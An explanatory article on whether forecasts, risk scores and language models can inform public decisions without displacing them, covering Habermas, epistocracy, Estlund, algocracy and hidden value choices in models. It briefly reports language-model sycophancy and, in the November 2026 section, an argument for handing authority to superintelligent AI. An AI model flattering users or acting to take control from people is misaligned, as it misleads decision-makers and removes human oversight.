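# Model-based advice and democratic decisions: whether forecasts, risk scores and AI can inform public choices without displacing them

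## What model-based advice is and when it displaces a decision

Model-based advice is a forecast, score, simulation or recommendation that a formal model or an AI system produces for someone who must make a public decision. Finance ministries use it to set budgets, health agencies use it to plan for epidemics, and judges see it in the files of defendants seeking release. Bauer (2026), in *Techniques in Science Advice*, calls computational models "indispensable" in policy-making, in fields as different as trade and public health. The person who receives the advice is normally free by law to ignore it, but may not be in practice. *Displacement* occurs when the advice determines the decision even though a person or body formally keeps the power to decide.

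Displacement is hard to detect from outside. One minister may follow a forecast because she has weighed it and found it convincing, and another because nobody in the ministry dares to do anything else, but the signed papers look the same. Displacement also differs from *technocracy*, government in which decisions rest on specialist knowledge and are justified by it. A parliament can openly hand control of interest rates to a central bank by statute and take it back the same way, whereas displacement can happen without anyone having voted for it. *Technocracy and democracy as spheres of justice in public policy* (Gilley, 2016) follows the old argument over who should rule from Plato to the present. That argument is mostly about open arrangements like the central bank's.

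### Three kinds of adviser

Forecasting and simulation models are sets of equations that link causes to effects. To estimate how much extra revenue a higher petrol duty would raise, a treasury's analysts first run their model with the duty unchanged. This produces the *baseline*, the "no change" forecast against which they measure a policy's effects. They then run the model with the higher duty, and the difference in revenue between the two runs is their estimate. If the baseline has too many petrol cars on the road in ten years, the estimate will probably be too high, even if the analysts understand how drivers would respond to the duty.

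A *risk score* is a number that estimates how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a score for the chance that the defendant will miss a court date. Developers build such a score by searching the records of past defendants for features associated with missed dates, such as age or earlier missed dates, and turning them into points that a clerk or a computer adds up. If the developers did their work well, a score of 20 per cent means that about 20 in every 100 people with similar records failed to appear. The score does not determine how much risk is too much, and whoever sets that limit makes a good part of the decision about release.

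A *language model* is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents, and most people use one through a chatbot. A council officer with 300 letters about a parking scheme might paste them in and ask for a summary. The treasury's model can only produce figures about revenue, but language models are an example of what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The officer can therefore also ask which parking scheme the council should choose, and will get an answer. The officer has no list of equations or points to inspect, only the text of the answer and any reasons given with it. Language models also tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to want, which is known as *sycophancy*, so an officer whose question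 reveals a preference for meters may get an argument in favour of them.

Any of these can become an *oracle*, an adviser (human or machine) whose answers people accept without access to the reasons behind them. This happens when the formula is secret, but also when it is published and nobody in the office has time to read it.

### Policy choices and case decisions

Ministers, parliaments and voters make policy choices, such as whether to raise a duty or close schools. Judges and caseworkers make case decisions, in which they apply rules set by others to one person or file. Risk scores are used mostly in case decisions, forecasts mostly in policy choices, and language models in both.

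Case decisions are much easier to study than policy choices. A caseworker handles hundreds of similar files, so researchers can count each *override*, a decision by the responsible person that departs from the model's recommendation, and compare what happened afterwards. The record is still incomplete, because a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that defendant would have come to court. For policy choices, most of the record is missing. A government either closes the schools in a given spring or keeps them open, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice.

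Caseworkers and ministers also face different pressures. A caseworker often reads a score alone, with more cases waiting. A minister usually receives a forecast after civil servants have summarised it, and has rival departments and an upcoming election to consider. So an experiment in which caseworkers rely too heavily on a score is weak evidence that a cabinet would rely too heavily on a forecast. Likewise, a cabinet's freedom to reject a forecast is weak evidence that a caseworker deciding whether to stop someone's benefit is free to reject a score. Findings from one setting may apply to the other, but that needs an argument, for instance that the same fear of blame influences both caseworkers and ministers.

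### Habermas's three relations between experts and politics

The standard framework for this subject comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's essay "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion", which Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, dates to 1963.

In the *decisionist* relation, politicians choose the ends and experts supply the means. For example, a cabinet decides to reduce traffic in the capital, and modellers then work out what charge would achieve that. *Communication on the Science-Policy Interface* (Sokolovska, Fecher and Wagner, 2019) traces the idea to the sociologist Max Weber. Weber thought scientists could make policy more rational as long as they avoided value judgements, which he thought nobody can make rationally.

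In the *technocratic* relation, expert analysis settles the matter instead. Schenuit (2017), in *Modelle wissenschaftlicher Politikberatung auf dem Prüfstand*, connects this relation with the sociologist Helmut Schelsky, who in 1961 described politics as becoming the experts' executive organ. The usual argument for it appeals to "objective necessities" such as growth, stability or national security. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, Habermas worried that once these count as fixed, nobody gets to ask what sort of growth or security people want, or why.

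In 2005 Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, told parliament that much of the population and of his cabinet had misgivings about casinos, but that the city's economy could not survive in the long term without them. Gilley reports that 52 per cent at a public forum the year before had opposed casinos on any grounds. Lee's justification was technocratic, but it probably did not displace the decision. An earlier prime minister had turned down a casino in 1970 because he feared its effect on morals, and nothing in Gilley's account suggests that Lee could not have done the same.

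In the *pragmatist* relation, each side corrects the other in public. Experts report what a goal would require and what else it would bring about, politicians and citizens reconsider the goal, and the experts then assess the revised one. According to an essay in the online magazine Cassandra Voices, publicity mattered so much to Habermas because he held that people could translate technical knowledge into practical knowledge only in the public sphere.

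Habermas favoured the pragmatist relation because he thought the other two, decisionism and technocracy, made public deliberation unnecessary. Decisionism treats people's values as given, for leaders to choose between or add up, so there is no point in trying to change anyone's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, technocracy reduces questions about the good life to technical problems for experts. The sociologist Peter Weingart, cited in Schenuit's report, criticises the decisionist model for having too little rationality and the technocratic model for having too little legitimacy.

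In practice, too, politicians cannot simply set the goals and leave experts to find the means. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, imagine a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewables, and the cheapest route turns out to include a great deal of bioenergy. Growing the crops changes how people use land, which may release greenhouse gases and raise food prices. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and may even have to reconsider the 2°C target. It could not have included food security from the start, because it did not yet know that its climate policy would affect food.

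When a minister decides first and then looks for a model that agrees with her, the result is easy to mistake for technocracy, but she has lost none of her power. Edenhofer and Kowarsch describe a common criticism of technocratic advice, that in practice it often becomes cover: a report presents a disputed political position as expert consensus and hides the value judgements or uncertainties underneath. Some policymakers want exactly such reports, and sycophantic chatbots make that kind of support easier to find.

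Sager used a written survey to test Habermas's three relations on the alcohol-prevention policies of the Swiss cantons. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policy designs, while those where either scientists or politicians had strong influence had better policy output. The best combination overall was a dominant administration with close ties to science. The study shows that Habermas's relations can describe real governments. But Switzerland has only 26 cantons, and Sager graded policies by their design and output, so a canton could score well even if its parliament played no active part.

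### Three questions, and a town that needs a flood barrier

Habermas's relations describe whole systems of government. For a single decision, three narrower questions are more useful:

- Could the decision-maker depart from the advice at a bearable cost?
- Can they give reasons beyond "the model says so"?
- Can those affected challenge the assumptions and change the result?

In a hypothetical river town, consultants simulate floods and estimate the baseline damage, with no new defences, at €2.5 million a year. A barrier costing €40 million would cut that to €0.5 million. This would save €2 million a year, or €50 million over 25 years without discounting, so the consultants recommend the barrier. The council votes for it fifteen to two.

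The council was legally free to vote the other way. But suppose the national government will contribute €30 million to flood defences, and only for the option that ranks first in an approved simulation. The barrier ranks first, which leaves the town to pay €10 million. The council would have preferred to raise the lowest houses and improve the warning system, for which the town would have to pay the full €20 million. If it cannot raise the extra €10 million, the advice has displaced the decision, and the fault lies in the grant rule, not in the simulation. The same simulation would have left the council free if the rule had only required a written explanation for choosing another option. Even without such a rule, councillors may feel pressure to follow the advice, because they will be blamed if they reject the barrier and the town floods, but can blame the consultants if they build it and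 it fails.

The next question is whether the mayor has her own reasons. If a reporter asks why the town is building a barrier and she replies that it did best in the simulation, she has only repeated the advice. She would be giving her own reason if she said that the barrier protects the old quarter, where many residents are too frail to evacuate at night, and that the council accepts the damage to the riverbank in exchange. She does not need to be able to run the simulation. Moore (2020) argues in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* that lay people can judge expert claims without reproducing the experts' reasoning. They can look at outward signs such as a track record or a conflict of interest, but they also need to engage with the substance enough to speak the specialists' language, if not to do their job. A fair check is to ask the mayor what result would have changed her vote. Of the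 three questions, this is the easiest to fake an answer to, because a chatbot can draft a page of reasons in seconds, and that page adds nothing to the recommendation if the chatbot also recommended the barrier.

*Contestability* is the practical ability of officials and citizens to challenge a model's assumptions, output or use and to have the result changed. Farmers upstream know that the drainage board is restoring an old flood meadow, which will hold back water whatever the council does. Suppose this lowers the baseline damage to €1.8 million a year, and the barrier would still leave €0.5 million of it. The saving falls to €1.3 million a year, or €32.5 million over 25 years, and the barrier no longer covers its cost. In a contestable process, the consultants have to answer the farmers' letter about the meadow and rerun the simulation, and the council sees the new figure before it votes.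 In many public consultations, the letter would go into an appendix. In a real case that Moore recalls, experts from Britain's agriculture ministry considered how fallout from the Chernobyl disaster affected Cumbrian farmers' sheep, but failed to recognise what the farmers knew.

Some answers matter more than others. A council that could not in practice have departed from the advice has lost control of the decision, however good the mayor's reasons sound. A council that could have departed from it and had its own reasons, but ignored the farmers, has kept its power to decide while denying residents their say. A council that passes every test has taken advice, even if it builds exactly what the consultants recommended.

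### How people misjudge advice

Someone can have every freedom that these questions cover and still use advice badly. *Automation bias* is relying too much on automated output, and it leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a judge detains a reliable defendant because a clerical mix-up gave him a high risk score, although the file shows that he has never missed a court date. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system failed to flag, as when a caseworker never looks at a forged payslip because the fraud software raised no alarm. Experiments can measure how often people make either error.

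*Selective adherence* is following advice when it fits one's beliefs or stereotypes and ignoring it when it does not. A caseworker who distrusts young single men might accept every high risk score they get and dismiss the low ones. She overrides the score often enough to look independent, but she is deciding by prejudice and can cite the score as support whenever it agrees with her.

*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, is giving advice less weight than it deserves because a machine produced it. If a councillor prefers the lock-keeper's hunch to a simulation with a good record on the last ten floods, the simulation will not displace the councillor's decision, but the town may flood as a result.

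Since these errors push in different directions, the override rate alone is little help in judging how well judges use a score. If judges depart from a score in 5 cases out of 100, they may be following it blindly, or the score may be good and those five the right exceptions. To tell which, we would need to know whether judges overrode the score in the cases where it was wrong. For defendants who stayed in jail, there is no outcome to check, because they had no chance to miss a court date.

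## Arguments for and against deferring to experts and models

Serious people recommend deference, though nobody recommends automation bias. If a simulation predicts floods better than the council does, the council might do best to follow it every time, even if no councillor can explain why it works. Philosophers developed most of the arguments about deference with human experts in mind, and only some of them apply to models without revision.

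### The case for deference

Defenders of *epistocracy*, or rule by the knowledgeable, want a state to share out formal power according to competence. *Estlund on Epistocracy* gives the bluntest argument for it in four lines:

1. Political questions have true or false answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If there are such answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

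Replace "elite" with "model", and this becomes an argument for letting a forecast settle the budget.

The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy in *Return of the Philosopher King?*, an excerpt from his book *Against Democracy*. He agrees that knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule, and argues instead from the harm that ignorant voters can do. Voters exercise power over other people, and many of them know very little about politics. Brennan argues that nobody should have to live under the decisions of incompetent rulers, so a state may reduce the power of incompetent voters to protect everyone else. He concludes that we should adopt some form of epistocracy if it turns out, with all its realistic flaws, to work better than democracy. He thinks there are good grounds to expect that one would, but admits that nobody has tried the most promising forms.

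The premise that voters know little about policy is well supported. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) quotes the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, who called public ignorance possibly the strongest finding in all of social science. But voters can tell a government something useful without knowing much about policy. Moore recalls the philosopher John Dewey's point that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. A voter who cannot name the health minister still knows that she waited nine months for an operation. Her vote gives politicians some of that information, and they can then ask experts what to do.

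The argument also needs experts who know better, and Friedman doubts that too. Moore (2021) sets out Friedman's reasons in *Architects and Engineers*. To solve a social problem, someone has to know whether it is real and serious, what causes it, what would fix it and what drawbacks the fix would have, including unintended ones. Most of this depends on how people will behave, which depends on what they believe. An economist who predicts the response to a higher petrol duty has to guess, among other things, whether drivers expect the next government to scrap it. *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023) argues that experts, including its own writers, can also be as eager as anyone else to believe what suits their politics.

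These doubts apply more to some models than to others. The case for deferring to a flood simulation is much stronger than for a forecast of how a new tax will affect growth over a decade. A council can check the simulation against the last ten floods, and a flood forecast does not change what the river does. Nobody can check the tax forecast until the decade is over, and by then much else will have changed.

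### Government by simulated oracle

Brennan lists several forms of epistocracy, among them extra votes for the competent and a veto for an expert body. The one closest to model-based advice is *government by simulated oracle*. Everyone votes and takes a quiz on basic political knowledge. In the version in Brennan's *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), the government then calculates what the voters would have wanted if they had been fully informed, and publishes the raw data so that newspapers and political scientists can check the calculation.

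Ahlstrom-Vij works out how this could be done, building on research by Scott Althaus. Take a referendum between Remain and Leave. A statistician fits a logistic regression, an equation that estimates each voter's chance of choosing Remain from her quiz score and her profile (age, income, education, religion, party and so on). In simplified form:

log-odds of Remain = a + b × quiz score + c × profile

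The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of voting Remain divided by the chance of voting Leave, and the statistician estimates a, b and c from the data. She then raises every voter's quiz score to the maximum, keeps their profiles the same and recalculates each voter's chance of voting Remain. Suppose b is 0.1 and a voter with two right answers out of six has a 45 per cent chance of voting Remain. With six right answers, that voter's chance would be 55 per cent. The "informed" result is the average of these new chances over all voters.

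Ahlstrom-Vij tried this on the British Election Study's 2017 survey, which asked people six knowledge questions and how they had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. Support for Remain rose from 49.4 to 54.5 per cent. It rose to 55.7 per cent when he took party and union membership out of the profile, but only to 51.9 per cent when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes. Remain won in all three versions. Where reasonable models differ, he suggests averaging several of them. But the highest and lowest results are 3.8 points apart, and in the real referendum Remain fell only 1.9 points short of half the vote, so the person who selects the variables could determine the winner of a close contest.

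The oracle would often leave the election result unchanged. Ahlstrom-Vij cites simulations of six US presidential elections in which the real winner won every time. Similar studies found that the outcome would probably have been different in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

A deeper problem is that the equation relies on comparisons between different people, not on observations of anyone learning. If people who follow politics closely also trust institutions more, and the profile omits trust, the estimated effect of knowledge will include an effect of trust. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a rich enough profile limits such errors, but a citizen on the losing side has no way to rule them out.

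Critics of epistocracy more often raise the demographic objection. In American surveys, white, rich, employed and male respondents tend to score higher on political knowledge, so most forms of epistocracy would give them more power. Brennan replies that advantaged groups already vote at higher rates, and that the oracle, which corrects for demographics, would favour them less than ordinary elections do. This is a good reply, but it does not make the oracle politically neutral. The economist Bryan Caplan says (Econlib, 2008) that informed preferences are generally more libertarian than people's actual ones, so a socialist who lost under the oracle would want to know who wrote the knowledge test.

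The same statistics can also serve as advice. *How to vote well* points British voters to a tool that estimates how they would have voted if fully informed. A voter who dislikes the estimate can ignore it, which would not be possible under the oracle.

### Estlund's objection: who made the expert boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a state should do, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". He argues that a state may force people to obey only if it can justify its rule in a way that every qualified point of view could accept, where "qualified" leaves out the crazy, the vicious and perhaps a few others. He also argues that any claim that a particular group knows best will meet qualified doubts, even when the claim is true, so the group's knowledge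 is not enough to justify its power.

Religion is his clearest example. If having the true faith gave people the right to rule, everyone else would have to accept government by believers in a faith they cannot see is true. Medicine is a weak counterexample. We let doctors make life-and-death choices, but a surgeon is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has consented, and most citizens have never consented to their government.

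Caplan answered Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He thought "because I know best" was a much better reason for holding power than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test of acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Estlund, however, argues for democracy on the grounds that it does better than chance and is the most reliable procedure that passes the test, rather than on the basis of numbers. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, we could settle elections by flipping a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, because the procedure tends to reach the truth and people with very different views can accept it.

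Caplan's charge of circularity still has some force, because much depends on which views are disqualified, and Estlund leaves that list open. For example, it is unclear whether a man who rejects all evidence on vaccines is unreasonable or holds a mistaken view that the state has to respect. But Estlund's question is also a problem for Brennan, because someone has to decide who counts as incompetent, and the people judged incompetent can ask what makes that person boss.

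The objection implies that a model's accuracy alone cannot settle who should decide. If a ministry has to base its budget on an independent forecast, the forecast has authority because parliament required the ministry to use it. A central bank's authority also comes from parliament.

### Blind deference, algocracy and domination

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can exchange reasons about the laws they have to obey. As *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* summarises her view, rule by experts skips the work of justifying policies to those citizens. It therefore requires "blind deference" and weakens self-government, even if the policies are good.

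Two of Lafont's critics think she asks too much. Goodin (2020) argues in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that if she wants anything like complete consensus, no real society will reach it, and that there are many reasonable ways to rely on others without deferring blindly. Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, adds that she overlooks the benefits of deferring to people who know more. They seem right about ordinary cases, such as a resident who trusts a flood map because rival consultants checked it and it was right last winter. *The expertocratic shortcut* objects instead that Lafont overlooks scientists who expect politicians to defer blindly to them. If politicians comply, the scientists' advice displaces the politicians' own judgment, and the citizens who elected them lose their say too.

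John Danaher takes Estlund's worry about experts and applies it to machines. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, uses that word for a situation in which algorithms limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Decisions that force people to do things need to be legitimate, which requires that people can take part in them and understand them.
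2. Governments increasingly rely on algorithms that people may be unable to understand.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Secrecy is a separate problem, and an agency can end it by publishing the code. But publication does not help if no human can follow what the code does. Danaher considers both resisting and accommodating such systems, and thinks neither response is likely to succeed without endangering other things we value.

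Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, finds Danaher's objection too simple. He argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate because it leads officials to violate the public's rights and their own obligations. An algorithm does not seem to have obligations in that sense, so he concludes that standards written for human rulers do not apply to it. This may hold for a state governed only by an algorithm. In a benefits office, however, a human official signs the decision and owes the claimant an explanation. If she cannot give one because the score is opaque, Danaher's objection still applies.

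Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) offers a less demanding standard than full understanding. It defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has arbitrary power over you. Merlo and Leung (2025), in *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, apply this idea to budgets. Citizens are dominated when the state can impose decisions they have no meaningful way to contest or influence. If a model's output settles such a decision and nobody can challenge that output, the model is part of the domination. On this view, a claimant whose income depends on a score she cannot challenge is unfree even when the score benefits her.

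The republican argument can also support independent experts. Governments know more about their budgets than parliaments do and can use that knowledge to mislead voters, so an outside forecaster makes ministers easier to challenge. But Merlo and Leung point out that the experts then have the advantage ministers used to have, so someone has to be able to challenge them too. The main difficulty is that people can abuse the right to challenge. Moore cites companies and campaigners who dispute a scientific consensus to manufacture doubt. A state that reopened every forecast on request would soon have no forecasts to use, so the republican standard needs rules about who can force a review and on what evidence.

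### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

Most political theorists want neither expert rule nor government without experts. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts help find the means. This resembles Habermas's decisionist relation, except that citizens, not leaders, choose the ends. In Moore's account, Christiano also wants expert consensus to filter public debate by ruling out some theories and leaving citizens and politicians to choose among the rest. A parliament could then argue about how fast to cut emissions, but not about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

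The filter works only if experts report their disagreements honestly. Moore mentions economists who admitted doubts about trade policy in private that they would not present in public. The filter also depends on public trust, which is uneven. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* reports research across European democracies in which citizens valued experts' independence and credentials but disapproved of their involvement in policy when it went against the citizens' interests and values.

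Moore is more interested in who gets to question experts than in how lay people can identify the true ones. In *representative* expertise, members of parliament question experts on the public's behalf, for which they need their own research staff. In *participatory* expertise, ordinary citizens ask the questions. The Citizens' Initiative Review, for example, brings together randomly selected people who examine competing claims about an issue and write a balanced summary for the public. In *associative* expertise, a group with a stake in an issue develops its own knowledge. AIDS activists changed how researchers ran clinical trials, partly because they could threaten to stop cooperating.

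These arrangements can interfere with each other. Patient groups may discover what official experts missed, but anti-vaccine groups can organise in the same way to undermine an immunisation programme that a parliament has approved. Organisers of citizens' panels often exclude activists for this reason, but they may then lose the people who know most about the problem.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court, in which experts argue for rival positions and question each other in front of a jury of citizens, who then give a verdict. Cross-examination is a good way to expose assumptions buried in a report. But a contest between two sides can make it seem that half the profession holds a fringe view, so a great deal depends on who picks the cases and the witnesses.

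Another disagreement is about what advice a minister should receive. In 2021 the UK's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation advised against vaccinating adolescents for COVID-19, but the government went against it. The philosopher Stephen John defends the government. According to Bschir and Lohse's *On Elephants and Octopuses* (2025), he thinks the advice was well founded but one-sided. The committee counted only direct health benefits to the adolescents, leaving out the effect on transmission and the benefit of having to self-isolate less often.

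John proposes having several panels, each making a proposal based on its own discipline and values, and letting ministers choose. He compares the panels to the blind men in the fable who each feel a different part of an elephant. Bschir and Lohse want experts from the different disciplines to sit on one panel, expose each other's blind spots, and then present a few policy options, each with its value priorities stated. They reply to John that nobody can be sure at the start of a pandemic what the problem is, so separate panels may not be describing the same problem.

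John worries that a joint panel would weaken its members' expertise, because each discipline's values are bound up with its standards of evidence. Bschir and Lohse answer that members can point out each other's limits without lowering anyone's standards. They add that a minister with many unconnected reports can easily cherry-pick. That is a weakness of John's proposal, but a joint panel would have more power, since a minister is unlikely to choose an option she was never shown. John's separate reports seem safer for a single yes-or-no question like the vaccine decision, but few ministers could combine such reports themselves in a long crisis with dozens of linked choices.

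### Thin and thick disagreements

Any division of labour needs a way to tell which questions belong to the experts. Merlo and Leung use a distinction from the philosopher Laura Valentini. A disagreement is *thin* when people share a goal and differ only about how to reach it, as when economists argue about how fast productivity will grow. It is *thick* when they differ about justice or the good society, such as whether the state should redistribute wealth. The argument for delegation is that a parliament can leave thin disagreements to experts and keep the thick ones, because thin disagreements do not involve a choice of goals and experts are better equipped to handle them.

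If political disagreements are mostly about whether policies would work, experts could take over a good deal of politics. Brown (2013), in *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics*, observes that the American fight over health care reform in 2009 and 2010 was largely about how much the reforms would cost and how far they would widen access. People who disagreed about whether health care is a right still argued mostly about whether the plan would work.

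Whether a vaccine does adolescents more good than harm is partly a question of values, even though it sounds like a matter for doctors and everyone involved presumably wanted adolescents to be well. Someone had to decide whether less self-isolation counted as a benefit. By leaving it out, the vaccine committee took a position on what matters in a teenager's life. Brown thinks that values enter at many stages of research, and wants public control of science for that reason.

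Delegating a narrow technical question can also change the broader political debate. Merlo and Leung describe this in Britain, where the Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts behind the budget. They argue that ministers may drop a policy whose effects are hard to quantify and turn to small measures whose effects the forecaster can estimate. This narrows the choice between a cautious state and an ambitious one, even though nobody has delegated that choice. Merlo and Leung blame the ministers, who could explain in public why they disagree with a forecast.

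People also mistake disagreements about facts for disagreements about values. Friedman argues that people who find the solution to a problem obvious tend to see their opponents as villains, because they can't think of another reason to oppose it. A dispute over whether rent control reduces the supply of flats then becomes a fight over who cares about tenants.

As a rule of thumb, a treasury can test whether to defer to experts on a question by giving it to economists with different politics. If a left-wing and a right-wing economist give similar estimates of revenue from the petrol duty, the minister can probably accept the figure. If their answers split along party lines, their assumptions may reflect different goals. The test fails when all the economists overlook the same thing, so the treasury should also ask people who are not economists.

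### The dispute among AI company leaders in November 2026

Mills reported in Axios (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 25 November 2026) that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI systems. Their reasoning is the argument from better outcomes, which holds that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that they are safer. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how widespread the view is.

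Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Rivals publicly took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

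Anthropic denied the charge. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. An Axios spokesperson replied that the outlet stood by its reporting and had covered Anthropic's response at length. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

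Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

Amodei's stated position on legitimacy is close to Estlund's view that better decisions do not by themselves give anyone or anything the right to govern. Amodei would not let AI govern, but his view is mixed on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction works for the cancer drug, because regulators and patients can still refuse it. It is less helpful for the case decisions that public agencies make every day. Stopping a family's benefit is a task that software could complete entirely, but it is also an exercise of state power over that family.

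## How value choices enter a model's numbers

Citizens can choose society's aims and leave the means to experts only if the experts' forecasts don't already have aims built into them. Most forecasts have some built in, because someone has to decide what to ask, what to count and how much each thing matters before a computer produces any figure. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) warns that these decisions are largely invisible by the time a simulation's output reaches regulators or legislators. The paper is about simulations in which language models play citizens, but a flood model in a spreadsheet has the same problem.

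### From the question to the weights

If the river town's council asks its consultants how to keep the river out of the town, they will compare walls, but if it asks how to keep residents safe, they may also look at paying families to move uphill. The choice of question also determines what nobody studies. Kurtulmus (2026), in *Science-based policymaking*, imagines a government committed to closing any factory that harms public health, and a factory that emits a gas no one has researched. The factory stays open because of that gap in research, even though no scientist has made a mistake.

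The consultants then choose which options to compare. A barrier may look excellent compared with doing nothing but mediocre compared with raising the lowest houses. The council will see the second comparison only if someone simulates raising the houses.

Modellers also choose which outcomes to include. They often leave out the misery of six months in temporary housing because it is harder to add up than repair bills. In one variant of the factory story, scientists have good evidence that the gas damages mental well-being, but they define health as physical health. In another, they know that the gas harms people but report only chemicals that harm more than 0.1 per cent of the population, and in both cases the factory stays open. A real example is the Imperial College London model that influenced Britain's early response to COVID-19, which projected cases, deaths and demand for intensive care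 but left out schooling, mental health and economic costs. Kurtulmus points out that these omissions need not have misled anyone who also had good studies of those other effects. The model could be fine for planning hospital beds but a poor main basis for deciding on a lockdown.

Advisers can also steer a decision by leaving out facts, without saying anything false. Suppose bike lanes and parks would improve residents' health equally, but parks would do more for the economy and bike lanes more for the environment. Advisers who prefer bike lanes can report the health and environmental benefits of both and omit the economic ones.

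The baseline contains choices too, as disputes over real budget forecasts show. In the river town, the barrier no longer covered its cost once the consultants included the restored flood meadow in the baseline. Whether to include it depends partly on how far the drainage board will keep its promises, which is a factual question, and partly on who should bear the loss if it does not. An old guess can also come to be treated as a fact. Luo and colleagues describe how a provisional simulation, once in the policy record, can become the baseline to which others fit their later models.

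Finally, someone has to weigh one group's losses against another's. Suppose the town can afford to protect only one bank of the river. On the north bank, a flood would do €200,000 of damage to each of 50 villas, or €10 million in total. On the south bank, it would do €25,000 of damage to each of 300 flats, or €7.5 million. If the consultants add up euros, they will recommend protecting the villas. If they count each euro lost on the south bank twice, because the tenants have few savings, the south bank's loss becomes €15 million and they will recommend protecting the flats. Adding up unweighted euros is also a value choice, because it gives a family more protection the more it has to lose. Researchers who measure the burden of disease face a similar choice when they decide whether a year of life should count for more at some ages than at others.

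### When a probability is high enough to act

Suppose a different town can build a barrier for €20 million, and that it would completely prevent a flood causing €100 million of damage. Call the probability of that flood *p*, the loss *L* and the cost *C*. Without the barrier, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, so building makes sense when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

The threshold is 20 / 100, or 0.20. Hydrologists put the probability at 0.15, which makes the expected loss €15 million. That is less than the barrier costs, so the advice is not to build.

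The €100 million covers repairs and lost business. Residents also care about the old church and about the elderly people who would never move back, so they value the loss at €150 million. Their threshold is 20 / 150, or about 0.13. The same forecast of 0.15 now gives an expected loss of €22.5 million and supports building. Better hydrology would settle this disagreement only if it moved the forecast below 0.13 or above 0.20. Consultants who report that "the barrier is not justified" have therefore chosen one of two views of what the town could lose. If they report the probability and the cost instead, the council can make that choice itself. Some software lets councillors change the weights and see how the recommendation changes.

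When two groups of experts each add the amount of caution that citizens want, the combined estimate can be more cautious than citizens wanted. Kurtulmus describes a coastal city whose citizens want to be moderately cautious about rising seas. Climate scientists think the probability of a damaging rise is between 10 and 20 per cent, with a best estimate of 15. To be cautious, they add a fifth and report 18. Economists put the damage at between $90 million and $160 million, with a best estimate of $125 million, and they also add a fifth and report $150 million. The expected damage is $18.75 million on the best estimates and $27 million, or 44 per cent more, on the reported ones. Sea defences costing $22 million would therefore seem worth building on the reported estimates but not on the best estimates.

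Neither group could have spotted the problem alone. Kurtulmus concludes that the advisory body that combines the evidence should check which values the total reflects. This makes sense, but it gives that body considerable power. A scientist who publishes one study can rarely foresee how others will combine it with their own, whereas a committee that assembles all the studies can steer the result. In the sea-defence case, it would be simpler for both groups to report their best estimates and ranges, and for the city to add its caution once, at the end.

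### What a loss in a hundred years is worth today

Many policies cost money now and prevent losses much later. To compare the two, economists convert a future loss into a present value with a *discount rate*, which works like an interest rate in reverse:

present value = future loss / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the yearly rate and *t* the number of years. A loss of €1 million in 100 years is worth about €249,000 today at a rate of 1.4 per cent, and about €15,000 at 4.3 per cent. If preventing the loss costs €100,000 today, the project passes easily at the lower rate and fails badly at the higher one.

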